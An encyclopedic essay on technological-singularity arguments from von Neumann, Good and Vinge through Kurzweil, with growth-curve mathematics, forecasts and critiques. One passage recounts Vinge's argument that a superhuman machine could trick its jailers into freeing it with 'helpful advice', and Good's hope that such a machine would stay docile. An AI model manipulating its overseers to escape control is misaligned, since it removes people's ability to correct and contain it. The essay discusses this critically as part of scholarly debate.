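# Singularity arguments after Kurzweil: self-improving AI, the widening capability gap, and whether people could still communicate with a superintelligence

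## The three claims and where they came from

The technological singularity is a hoped-for or feared point when technological change, driven by greater-than-human intelligence, becomes too fast or strange for people to foresee. The word comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a quantity becomes infinite. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and author, made the idea famous, but the main arguments for it are older than his books and sometimes differ from what he wrote.

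People who argue for a singularity tend to make three claims at once: AI will speed up its own development, the resulting systems will become far more capable than people, and people will then be unable to communicate with them. Any one of these can be true while the others are false, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the next.

### A chain with four links

Set out in full, the argument starts one step earlier:

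1. Machines reach human level in intellectual work, including the work of designing machines.
2. They improve themselves, or build their successors, at a rising pace.
3. The capability gap, meaning the difference between what AI systems and people can do, widens with no limit close at hand.
4. People can no longer communicate with what results.

The first link is a forecast about engineering, and a person can accept it without accepting the rest. The second depends on how quickly research gets harder as machines get better at it. Each improvement may be harder to find than the last, and if difficulty grows faster than ability, progress slows even when machines do all the work. Recursive self-improvement, the loop in which AI systems help build their more capable successors, can therefore continue for years without speeding up progress. Writers who speak of an intelligence explosion mean something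 stronger, a large acceleration of AI progress caused by the loop itself.

The third link depends on how far machine ability can rise above human ability. Progress could accelerate sharply for two years and then reach a limit not far above the best human minds. A century of steady improvement could also open an enormous gap without any acceleration, so the third link can hold even if the second fails. The gap also varies by task, so a machine may be far ahead of people at chess and behind them at plumbing.

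The fourth link concerns minds and language, and growth curves can't show whether it holds. Even a system no smarter than its makers might be impossible to understand, and a very capable one might explain itself well.

Chains of this kind are weaker than they seem. Someone who gives each of four links a 70% chance of holding if the earlier ones hold should give the whole argument a chance of about 24%.

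### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The first known use of "singularity" for technology is reported second-hand in *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958), a memoir of the mathematician, who had died the year before. Ulam recalled a conversation with him about the ever accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be nearing "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. Ulam's sentence is a paraphrase that doesn't mention machine intelligence, and he gives no date for the conversation. It comes straight after a remark by von Neumann that humanity might one day lose its curiosity about science.

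The word "essential" may matter. In complex analysis, a function near an essential singularity doesn't simply grow. Its values come arbitrarily close to every complex number, however small the region around the point, so its behaviour farther away is no guide. Nobody can now tell whether von Neumann meant the technical term. His own essay *Can We Survive Technology?* (1955) is about ordinary industry, and the worry in it is that the industrial revolution kept accelerating until it ran out of geographical and political room.

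I. J. Good, a British statistician, brought machines into the argument. *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959) is the text of a lecture he had given at IBM the previous December, mostly about how far designers should imitate the brain. On page 17 he predicted that an "explosion" would follow once a machine was good enough to design a better one. People would hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines, and the outcome might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race.

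The better-known version comes from Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. (The usual word now is superintelligence, for a system that greatly outperforms the best humans in practically all intellectual work.) Designing machines is one such activity, so Good argued that the machine could design better ones and that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. He also thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did, which counts against his estimate of when the machine would be built but not against his argument about what would happen if it were.

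Good did not accept the fourth link. He expected the machine to need to be very good at ordinary language, so that its instructor could teach it quickly and later learn from it. His famous proviso, that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control, also depends on the machine being able to explain this and on people understanding the explanation.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, shifted the emphasis to what people can no longer foresee. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) described "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He quoted Ulam's sentence but judged that von Neumann had been thinking of normal progress. For Vinge, superhuman intelligence was the essence of the singularity,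 and without it there would be only a glut of technical riches. He listed four routes to it: AI, large computer networks that "wake up", intimate links between computers and their users, and biological improvement of the human brain. The last two involve changing people, so a gap between machines and unimproved people need not extend to everyone.

Kurzweil connected the idea to long-run trends in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), the essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) and, at full length, *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He argued that the rate of progress of evolving systems, including technology, itself grows exponentially, and called this the law of accelerating returns. He used it to make the predictions he is best known for, human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity by 2045, and kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024).

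### Three schools that do not add up

By 2007 "singularity" had so many meanings that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sorted the people who used the word into three schools. In a post on the institute's blog that year, he identified a modest core claim and a strong one for each school.

The accelerating change school, whose leading figure is Kurzweil, argues that technological progress speeds up further progress, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. The strong form of the argument adds that this change follows smooth curves, which people can use to predict fairly precisely when a given technology will arrive.

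Yudkowsky placed Vinge in what he called the event horizon school, after the boundary of a black hole, past which an outside observer sees nothing. Its core claim is that smarter-than-human minds will make the future different in kind from anything before. Its strong claim is that the future is absolutely unpredictable once such minds exist, because knowing what a smarter mind will do takes a mind at least as smart. Yudkowsky uses the example of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997. A person would have to play at its level to know where it would move.

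The intelligence explosion school comes from Good, and Yudkowsky counted himself a member. Its proponents argue that intelligence produces technology, so technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. In the strong version, each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and the process surges to superintelligence before it reaches physical limits.

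As Yudkowsky pointed out, the core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to contradict one another. A forecaster might extend today's trend in computer chips past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI and describe the year 2099. If the event horizon is real, that description is worthless, because the forecaster can't outguess a superior mind. The trend line is also wrong if the explosion is real, because research would by then run at the speed of transistors rather than neurons. The explosion and the event horizon also conflict, because expecting intelligence to surge until physics stops it is a large prediction about the far side of the horizon, where prediction is supposed to be impossible.

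A weaker version of the event horizon claim avoids the last conflict. Someone who cannot predict any of Deep Blue's moves can still predict that it will win. People may similarly be able to predict what a system will achieve without predicting the steps it will take, at least when they know its aims, though they might not know a superintelligence's.

Yudkowsky closed by crediting Vinge with coining the word, which overlooks Ulam's earlier use of it. More importantly for the three claims, none of the schools he listed holds that people would be unable to communicate with a superintelligence. Accelerating change bears on the first claim, and the intelligence explosion on the first and second. The event horizon school bears on the third only by holding that people can't predict what a superintelligence would do.

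### Three shapes of growth

Much of the confusion over "exponential" progress comes from using the word for three different curves. In exponential growth, a quantity grows at a constant proportional rate, so one that doubles in the first year doubles every year after that. In double exponential growth, that proportional rate rises exponentially. In hyperbolic growth, the quantity reaches infinity at a finite date.

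All three columns in the table start at 1. The exponential column is 2ᵗ, where t is the number of years. The double exponential column doubles once in the first year, twice in the second and four times in the third. The hyperbolic column is 5/(5 − t).

| Year | Exponential | Double exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 8 | 128 | 2.5 |
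| 4 | 16 | 32,768 | 5 |
| 5 | 32 | about 2.1 billion | infinite |
| 6 | 64 | about 9 billion billion | no value |

The hyperbolic curve is the lowest of the three at year 4 but reaches infinity at year 5. Its first doubling takes 2.5 years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into exactly five years. This is a singularity in the mathematical sense, and the other two curves don't have one. The double exponential also doubles faster and faster, but its doubling times shrink too slowly to add up to a finite total, so it has a finite value at every date.

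In hyperbolic growth, feedback makes the proportional growth rate rise in step with the level already reached, so a system twice as capable improves twice as fast in percentage terms. In double exponential growth, the rate rises only with the logarithm of the level, and in exponential growth it stays constant. The dispute about whether AI progress will "explode" is in large part about which of these patterns the self-improvement loop resembles.

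No physical quantity becomes infinite, so a hyperbolic curve that fits past data must fail before the date when it would reach infinity, and it can't be used to predict what happens instead. Kurzweil's law has no such date, whether it is read as exponential or double exponential. His 2045 is the year he expects capability to reach a level high enough to call a singularity. Vinge wrote of "an exponential runaway", though an exponential stays finite at every date. According to Yudkowsky, an old FAQ from the Extropians, a futurist movement, instead defined the singularity as the moment when technology develops fastest, just before it starts to slow. That moment is the middle of an S-shaped curve, which also stays finite.

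Current models of takeoff, the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, address the feedback more directly. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, for instance, distinguishes a feedback loop in software from loops in chip technology and chip production.

### Five grades of losing touch

The fourth link needs dividing too. The incommunicability claim is that beyond some capability gap people can no longer exchange meaningful reasons and explanations with an AI system. Under that heading writers move between at least five claims, here in rising order of strength:

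1. *No prediction*: people cannot predict what the system will do.
2. *No unaided following*: people cannot follow its reasoning without help.
3. *No teaching*: nobody, the system included, can bring people to understand its conclusions.
4. *No checking*: people cannot find out whether its conclusions are right, by any test open to them.
5. *No exchange*: people and the system cannot pass meaningful messages to each other at all.

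People often cannot predict what someone more skilled will do. A club player cannot predict a grandmaster's next move but can often see the point of it once the grandmaster explains. Students also often need a good teacher to follow a hard proof. Good conceded a similar inability to predict when he asked who he was to guess what principles later machines would devise, but in the same paper he expected the machine to teach.

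The claim becomes serious if no teaching would be enough, because a person who can learn a conclusion with help is still exchanging reasons. The limit could be one in principle, meaning that a human mind could never grasp the conclusion with any aid or any amount of time. It could also be one in practice, meaning that a person could grasp it, but only with more time or effort than people can spare, as when an explanation would take forty years to study. Either limit might leave a government unable to understand the conclusion in the short term, but better teaching could remove only the limit in practice.

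People can sometimes check a result they do not understand. In 1903 the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2⁶⁷ − 1 equals 193,707,721 times 761,838,257,287. Anyone can confirm the product by hand without knowing how he found the factors. The order of the grades is not perfectly strict, since people can also understand a claim that no one has yet managed to check, such as "chess is a draw with best play."

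The animal comparisons usually offered to show that people and a superintelligence could not communicate at all support only a far weaker claim. Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight. If it would not, the example illustrates a limit on what a dog can be taught, but dogs and their owners still communicate all day about food, walks and strangers at the door.

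Vinge's argument against locking up a superhuman machine supports the same conclusion. He reasoned that a mind that thought a million times faster than its jailers would eventually come up with "helpful advice" that set it free. This assumes that the jailers could communicate with the machine well enough to understand its advice and act on it, but would fail to see what the advice was for.

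## Kurzweil's case from long-run trends

Kurzweil started from history, whereas Good and Vinge reasoned about what a machine cleverer than its designers would do. He plotted how fast technology had improved, found that the pace kept rising, and extended the curve. His trends bear mainly on the claim that progress accelerates. He needs further arguments about hardware, software and brains to conclude that machines will become far more capable than people. He expects people to merge with those machines, so he doesn't expect everyone to lose the ability to communicate with them.

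### One technology after another

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) blames many bad forecasts on an "intuitive linear" view of progress. People assume that change will continue at today's pace in the coming decades, because a short stretch of an exponential curve looks like a straight line, so they underestimate what technology can achieve in the long run.

Kurzweil's alternative has two feedback loops. In the first, each stage of an evolving system supplies the tools for the next, so the next stage arrives sooner. Engineers, for example, use today's computers to design tomorrow's. He applies this to life as well as technology. The first cells took billions of years to evolve, the major changes of the Cambrian period took tens of millions, and *Homo sapiens* took hundreds of thousands. Early people needed tens of thousands of years for fire and the wheel, and by 2001 a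 comparable shift took a few years. In the second loop, people spend more on improving a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, which raises the growth rate itself.

Kurzweil accepts that every particular method eventually reaches a limit. Progress with one method follows an S-curve, which starts slowly, climbs fast and then flattens near the limit. But engineers who reach a limit look for another method, and a new S-curve begins. In *The Singularity Is Near* he called the result "a cascade of S-curves". Each curve is steeper than the one before, as *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes it, and together they keep the overall trend exponential.

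His main evidence is the price of computation. He plotted how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy, adjusted for inflation, using 49 well-known calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. The machines used five successive technologies: electromechanical parts, relays, vacuum tubes, single transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, covers only the last of these. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over.

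Kurzweil plotted the computing power per dollar of 49 machines on a logarithmic scale, where steady exponential growth makes a straight line, and the plot curved upward. Computing power per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote.

Fisher and Severini point to an American historian, Henry Adams, who saw a law in figures like these before Kurzweil did. In 1904, Adams derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the doubling of coal extraction. He expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. The acceleration he noticed was real, but he could infer very little from it about how long it would last.

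### Two steps to a double exponential

Kurzweil's essay includes a small mathematical model. Let V be computing power per dollar and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that power is proportional to knowledge, V = c₁W, and that computers add to knowledge in proportion to their power, dW/dt = c₂V. Putting the first equation into the second gives

dW/dt = kW, where k = c₁c₂.

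Anything that grows in proportion to its own size grows exponentially, so W = W₀e^(kt), and V grows at the same rate. The doubling time is therefore fixed, which can't explain why the trend for his 49 machines curved upward.

He therefore adds spending on computation, N, which he assumes grows exponentially at its own rate g. The knowledge gained each year now depends on how many computers people buy as well as on how good each one is, so dW/dt = c₂NV. With N = N₀e^(gt), this becomes

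dW/dt = kN₀e^(gt) × W.

The proportional growth rate of W is now kN₀e^(gt), which itself rises exponentially. The solution is

W = W₀ × exp[(kN₀/g)(e^(gt) − 1)],

a double exponential. Kurzweil's printed solution is slightly different. Time appears twice in its exponent, multiplied together, so the growth rate in it rises by the same amount each year and not by the same percentage. But the slip doesn't hurt his case, because his equation, solved correctly, gives what he claimed.

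If spending stayed constant, the model would give only ordinary exponential growth, so all the extra acceleration comes from people spending more on computers each year. The model also has no term for ideas becoming harder to find, although diminishing returns to research could cancel either feedback loop.

Kurzweil wanted a growth curve that stays finite. In a 2003 exchange with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec, he preferred an equation in which capability A grows at a rate proportional to A × log A. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that this too produces a double exponential. The equation makes sense if A counts researchers and each becomes slightly more productive, in step with log A, as their number grows. If the growth rate were instead proportional to A raised to any fixed power above 1, the curve would reach infinity at a finite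 date. Kurzweil found it "hard to explain how we could get infinite knowledge" from a finite world. When the writer Kevin Kelly criticised the idea of the singularity, Kurzweil (2006) answered in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* that the word referred to an event horizon, not a point of infinity.

### Twenty thousand years in a century

The essay's best-known claim is that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2001. The calculation assumes that the rate doubles every ten years. Kurzweil appears to have credited each decade with the rate reached at its end, so that the first decade counts as 20 years of progress, the second as 40 and the tenth as 10,240:

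10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years.

This overstates the total because the rate reaches its final value only at the end of each decade. If the rate rises smoothly, the sum becomes an integral, (10 / ln 2) × (2¹⁰ − 1), or about 14,800 years. His claim that people would see a century of progress in 25 years has the same flaw. Using each decade's final rate gives exactly 100 years of progress (20 in the first decade, 40 in the second, and 40 in the next five years), but with smooth growth that much progress takes about 30 years.

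A total of 14,800 years would be almost as startling as 20,000, so the main problem is the unit, not the arithmetic. Kurzweil measures progress by how quickly one paradigm replaces another, but there is no agreed way to count paradigms or to decide whether two are equally large. Computations per dollar are measurable but are not the same thing as progress.

The historian Michael Bess objects in *Appendix L*, an online supplement to his book, that such growth is unsustainable. In his reading of *The Singularity Is Near*, progress doubles in fourteen years, then in seven, and so on. If the intervals kept halving, they would add up to 28 years, and progress would become infinite in about 2028. Under Kurzweil's assumption that the rate of progress doubles each decade, progress would not become infinite at any date. The first 20 years' worth of progress would take 12.5 years, and the next three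 20-year amounts would take 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years. The intervals keep shrinking, but their sum grows indefinitely. Physical limits still apply, but Kurzweil expected them to matter only after this century.

### 2029, 2045 and the merger

According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), an essay on technological optimism, Kurzweil expects that in 2029 machines will match people at every task. He expects that by 2045 people will have multiplied their effective intelligence a billion-fold by merging with the intelligence they created.

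Kurzweil's dates depend partly on his estimate of the brain's computing capacity. In the 2001 essay, he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. On his curve, $1,000 would buy that much computation in about 2023, and as much as all human brains together in about 2049. He thought an error in the brain estimate would matter little, because with computing power doubling every year or faster, being off by a factor of 100 would move the date by only about six years.

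Kurzweil says plainly that such hardware would not be intelligent by itself. He expected the software to come mainly from reverse-engineering the brain with better scanners. By about 2030, robots the size of blood cells would also travel through the brain's capillaries and record its connections. Once a machine reached human level, he thought it would "necessarily soar past it". A computer can pass what it has learned to millions of others, while a person who learns French can't copy the skill into a friend's head. The computer also has faster circuits and a better memory.

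Kurzweil's answer to the resulting gap is for people to merge with AI. In *The Singularity Is Nearer*, he predicts that during the 2030s tiny robots in the brain will link the upper layers of the neocortex to simulated neurons in the cloud. The biological part of such a mind would stay roughly the same size while the electronic part grew as the price of computation fell, until nearly all the thinking was electronic. He considers the resulting civilisation still human, though in 1999 he predicted that people without implants would be unable to participate meaningfully in conversations with people who had them.

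On Kurzweil's own dates, machines match people in 2029 and brain links arrive some years later, so machines would pull ahead before anyone could merge with them. The links also look distant, because the implants now in human trials need surgery and typically read from about a thousand electrodes, in a brain with tens of billions of neurons.

The main change in the 2024 book is the route to human-level software. Kurzweil now gives much of the credit to deep learning, the training of large neural networks on large amounts of data. He also describes intelligence expanding by a factor of millions rather than a billion.

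Kurzweil's earlier predictions for specific years have a mixed record. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* he expected the typical computer of 2009 to be a tablet or something smaller, which was the right direction but too early. For 2019 he expected computers to be largely invisible, with images projected straight onto the retina, and life expectancy to exceed 100, none of which happened. He was close in expecting "prevalent reports" by 2019 of computers passing the Turing test (in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation), though not rigorously.

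### The dates beside current forecasts

Kurzweil's predicted date of 2029 is now within the range of ordinary forecasts, though forecasters disagree about both the date and what event they are predicting. Metaculus, a public forecasting site, listed two questions on general AI in July 2026, with about 1,800 and 1,900 forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts and a group of superforecasters (people with unusually good records in forecasting competitions) for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026).

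| Forecast | Date | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2029 | An AI can do everything that any human being can do |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | August 2028 | One system passes a text-based Turing test, does well on a test of ambiguous sentences and a school mathematics exam, and learns an old video game |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | October 2032 | One system passes a long adversarial Turing test, answers exam questions across many subjects, writes good code and assembles a model car |
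| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | 2047 | AI outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | 2050 | The same |

The institute's two dates assume that such AI arrives before 2100, and the median expert gave that an 80% chance. Without that assumption, the dates would be later. But the institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

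Kurzweil's definition is broader than any of the others because it includes physical work, yet his date is earlier than those forecast for all but the weakest definitions. Forecasts of human-level AI are also not direct evidence about 2045, because the argument about acceleration concerns what happens after AI reaches that level.

### The complexity brake

In October 2011 Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves disputed the 2045 date in *MIT Technology Review*. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* sets out their argument. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and engineers could get that software in three ways: by understanding the brain in scientific detail, by copying a brain, or by building something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought all three unlikely by 2045. They argued that scientists had only begun to understand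 human cognition, that copying a brain from a scan would still require a theory of how its parts behave, and that AI research seemed far from building an equivalent from scratch.

Allen and Greaves based their argument on a general claim about research, which they called the complexity brake. As scientists learn more about a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge to make further progress, and they have to extend or replace their theories more often. Breakthroughs come irregularly. The online argument map *Existential risk from AI* reproduces a passage in which Allen and Greaves did allow that a singularity might happen one day.

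In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen seemed not to have read *The Singularity Is Near* and had cited only the 2001 essay. On software, he cited a production-planning problem that computers solved about 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000. On complexity, he argued that the brain's design must be simpler than the brain looks, because the genome contains that design. Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick* quotes him putting the compressed genome at about 50 million bytes, "a level of complexity we can handle".

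The genome argument is weaker than the one about software. Even a short genome can be very hard to interpret, because genes build a brain through chemistry that biologists still can't fully simulate. An adult brain also holds everything the person has learned, which is not in the genome.

Since 2011, developers have made their largest gains by building AI from scratch, the route that Allen and Greaves dismissed most quickly. They trained neural networks on huge amounts of text without any detailed theory of human cognition, so the lack of such a theory was not the obstacle that Allen and Greaves took it to be. Kurzweil had expected brain scans to supply the design, but they did not. Progress in neural networks doesn't refute the general claim that research gets harder as it advances. AI Impacts judged that Allen and Greaves hadn't offered enough support to settle that claim, since they gave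 no comparable measures of progress in brain science and AI.

### S-curves inside S-curves

Theodore Modis, a physicist who forecasts for businesses, reviewed Kurzweil's 2005 book for a journal and came away thinking it unscientific. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, argues that every natural exponential turns out to be the early part of an S-curve. His model is the logistic curve,

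X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−α(t − t₀))),

where M is the ceiling, t₀ the midpoint and α the steepness. Growth depends both on how much has already happened and on how much room remains. Early on there is plenty of room, and the curve is almost exactly exponential. By Modis's calculation the two differ by 15% only when the process has reached 13% of its ceiling.

Modis then tries to estimate a limit on this growth. Kurzweil wrote of technologies approaching the "knee" of their curves, where growth begins to transform society. Modis points out that an exponential has no knee, since the position of the apparent bend depends on the graph's scale. But if the knee means the moment when a technology starts to have serious effects, he argues, it should come at roughly a tenth of the ceiling. He places it at 7% of the ceiling for US oil production, 8% for world population and 11 to 13% for transistors on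 a chip. That leaves room for growth by a factor of at most 14 after the knee, far too little for a singularity.

According to Modis, Kurzweil concedes that the overall trend must eventually flatten but thinks this will happen long after the singularity, and he expects new S-curves to replace old ones until then. Modis answers that these small S-curves sit inside a larger one, which also flattens.

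Both accounts fit the past, because the early part of an S-curve doesn't show where it will level off. Modis did make testable forecasts, however, and several have failed. When Intel was about to release a chip with 3.1 billion transistors, he expected transistor counts to double fewer than three more times. Nvidia's H100, an AI processor released in 2022, has 80 billion, about 26 times as many. He also expected internet use outside the United States and the European Union to level off at about 33% of the population within ten years, although he allowed for more growth much later. By 2022, about two-thirds of the world's population was online. His oil example also went wrong, in a way that fits Kurzweil's argument. American output fell by almost half between 1970 and 2008, but then a new method, shale drilling, raised it to a record in 2023.

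These failures show that Modis set his ceilings too low, but higher ceilings may still exist, and a replacement may not always be ready when an old technology reaches its limit.

### Who chooses the milestones

Modis also tested acceleration across the whole of history. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (2024), he takes 27 milestones, assumes they are equally important, and gives each a higher value the sooner the next one followed. A logistic curve fitted to the running total has its midpoint in about 1990, which would mean the rate of change has already peaked. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis writes that an exponential trend would have produced further milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that he saw none. His logistic curve puts the next milestone in about 2033.

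Another historian could count the smartphone or the language model, which would change the result of the test. The most damaging complaint about Kurzweil's own charts is also about the choice of events. People who list the great events of the past remember many from recent centuries and few from the Stone Age, so their lists will seem to speed up towards the present whatever actually happened. In the 2005 book Kurzweil answered this complaint by combining fifteen lists from different sources, all of which showed acceleration. This rules out that he invented the pattern by picking events to suit himself, but fifteen lists with the same bias towards recent events would also produce it.

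Scientific American mentions the physicist Jonathan Huebner, who used other measures and found that the rate of innovation peaked in 1873 or 1916, depending on the measure. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter under *review of kurzweil the singularity is near* suspected that technological progress would look nothing like an exponential if Moore's law and its consequences were excluded. Another replied that many technologies, from crop yields to solar power, do follow exponential or logistic curves for long periods, but neither commenter offered a systematic count.

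The data on computation are harder to dismiss. Kurzweil chose famous machines, which were probably better than average for their time, but this affects the height of the curve more than its slope. His claims about the price of computation are also precise enough to check against later data.

### The price of computation since 2001

Computation did keep getting exponentially cheaper. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) cites a finding that the graphics processors used in machine learning doubled in performance per dollar about every two years. Lower-precision arithmetic and other specialised designs increased it by up to a further factor of ten. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) gives a slower rate for graphics processors between 2006 and 2021, about 26% a year, or a doubling every three years.

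Computing power per dollar has not kept up with Kurzweil's double exponential. The formula he fitted to his 49 machines predicts a rise by a factor of about 1,550 between 2015 and 2025, with a doubling time of less than eleven months by 2025. Doubling every two years gives a factor of 32 over a decade, and growth of 27% a year, the recent rate in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, gives 11. Even the full tenfold gain from specialised designs would leave a large shortfall, and most of that gain can't be repeated, because designers who have already cut numbers from 32 bits to 8 or 4 have few bits left to remove.

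Kurzweil was right that Moore's law would falter before 2020. The cost of each logic gate stopped falling at its old pace with the chips of the early 2010s, and growth in density slowed a few years later. Between Nvidia's A100 and H100 AI processors, density rose by only half in about three years, and the price per transistor went up. But the sixth technology he expected to restore the pace has not taken over. Chips now use some three-dimensional structures, but the nanotube computers he had in mind have not arrived.

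This is evidence against his mechanism as well as his numbers. Companies spent far more on computing over these years, as his model assumes, but computing power per dollar improved more slowly, when the model predicts it should have improved faster.

Slower growth also makes Kurzweil's dates more sensitive to errors in his estimate of the brain's computing power. He thought that underestimating it by a factor of 100 would delay his dates by about six years, but the delay is thirteen years if computing power per dollar doubles every two years and nineteen if it grows 27% a year. He expected $1,000 to buy the equivalent of a brain in 2023. That year, a dollar an hour rented about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second on the best AI chips. At that price, the computing power he attributed to a brain cost $50 an hour to rent, so $1,000 paid for only twenty hours.

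AI still became much more capable. Developers trained their models in data centres that cost billions of dollars instead of waiting for brain-scale hardware to fall to the price of a laptop. Cheaper computation helped, but larger budgets and better training methods made up for the gains that Kurzweil had predicted from his curve and chipmakers had not delivered. If human-level AI arrives in 2029, Kurzweil will have been right about the date, even though the curve he used to support it had already failed.

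## The case that machines designing machines leads to an explosion

Good's argument doesn't depend on Kurzweil's curves. It would still apply once machines took over designing machines, even if computers had improved slowly and unevenly for a century. The argument bears on the claim that AI progress will accelerate and, if the acceleration lasts long enough, on the claim that machines will pull far ahead of people.

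### The premise Good left out

Written out as steps, the argument that Good made in 1965 is:

1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. By definition, it will be far better than people at all intellectual work, including designing machines.
3. So the machine can design better machines than people can.
4. *Unstated:* each improvement makes the next one large enough, and brings it soon enough, for the gains to build up and not die away.
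5. So there will be an intelligence explosion, which will leave human intelligence far behind.

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) argues that if people designed the machine, and it can design something better than anything people can design, then it can design something better than itself.

Even if every machine designs a better one, the improvements may be too small to produce an explosion. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10% more intelligent, the successor manages a gain of 5%, the next 2.5%, and so on. No machine in the series is more than about 21% more intelligent than the first. Timing matters as much as size. If the first generation takes a year to build, and each one is 10% better than the last but takes twice as long, a century is enough for only six generations and a total gain of 77%.

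A parody shows how much the argument depends on its unstated premise. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers recounts that a teacher in the audience at one of his discussions suggested replacing Good's machine with a "superteacher", someone trained to surpass all existing teachers. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Few people would believe this, because a teacher who is 10% better need not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and human brains limit what any teacher can achieve. Good's defenders can reply that engineers can enlarge or redesign a computer but not a pupil, but they then need evidence about how much such changes help.

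Vinge gave a reason to expect rapid gains. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection allows, while people can test ideas in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran these simulations much faster than people do would speed up the process again. This is an analogy with one earlier change, and Vinge didn't estimate how hard the later problems would be. For his dates, he relied on the historical trend in hardware, since three of his four routes to superhuman intelligence depend largely on better hardware.

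The difference from Kurzweil came up in a conversation Yudkowsky describes in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). In 2001 he asked Kurzweil about a chart on which a $1,000 computer matched a human brain, then became a thousand times as powerful, then a billion times, all on one steady trend. He wanted to know why the trend would stay the same once minds that powerful were designing the chips. Kurzweil answered on the spot that superintelligence was what would keep Moore's law going. Yudkowsky thought this confused cause and effect. Chips improve because engineers work on them, so faster engineers should improve them faster. The trend would continue unchanged only if chips became harder to improve at the same rate as their designers became more capable, and Yudkowsky saw no reason to expect that.

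### Infinitely many doublings in four years

Speed provides the simplest example of such a loop. Chalmers traces the argument to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff and quotes a version with numbers from an article Yudkowsky wrote in 1996. Suppose the speed of computers doubles with every two years of design work. When AI systems that match human designers take over, the first doubling takes two years. The systems then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on:

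2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

The result is hyperbolic growth, but only if designing a faster chip consists entirely of thinking and never gets harder. Someone must also pay to move all the AI designers onto the new chips as soon as those chips exist, and manufacturing must either take no time or speed up in step with the designers.

Suppose instead that each cycle includes six months of building and testing hardware that nobody can shorten. The doublings then take 2 years, 1.25 years, 0.875 years and so on, but never less than six months. After just over four years, computers are eight times as fast, and from then on growth is close to exponential.

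Solomonoff's own model works with money and numbers of machines. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) lets c be the size of the computer science community, human and artificial, with the human part set at 1. He lets x be the computing power that a dollar buys, and R the yearly spending on artificial researchers. If R is 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys as many artificial researchers as there are human ones. The two equations are

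dc/dt = Rx and d(ln x)/dt = Ac.

The first means that the community grows as fast as money can buy machines, and the second that computing gets cheaper faster when more researchers work on it. Solomonoff chose A so that the human community alone would halve the cost of computing every four years, and a community twice as large would halve it every two. Combining the equations gives

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R.

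Because the growth of c depends on its square, c becomes infinite in a finite time for any positive level of spending. Solomonoff calculated that this would take 4.62 years for R = 1, 11.11 years for R = 0.1 and 21.51 years for R = 0.01. An exact solution gives about a tenth of a year less in each case. A hundredfold increase in spending therefore shortens the time by a factor of less than five.

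Solomonoff guessed that 10,000 machines with the computing power of a human brain would match the whole field, and that they would cost $100 million in about 2025. If spending were $10 million a year, his equations would reach infinity in about 2036. The community would take more than five years to double and nearly ten to grow tenfold, but only one more year to reach a hundred times its original size, six weeks before the equations reach infinity. By then, the cost of computing would have to halve every two weeks, which no chip factory could come close to.

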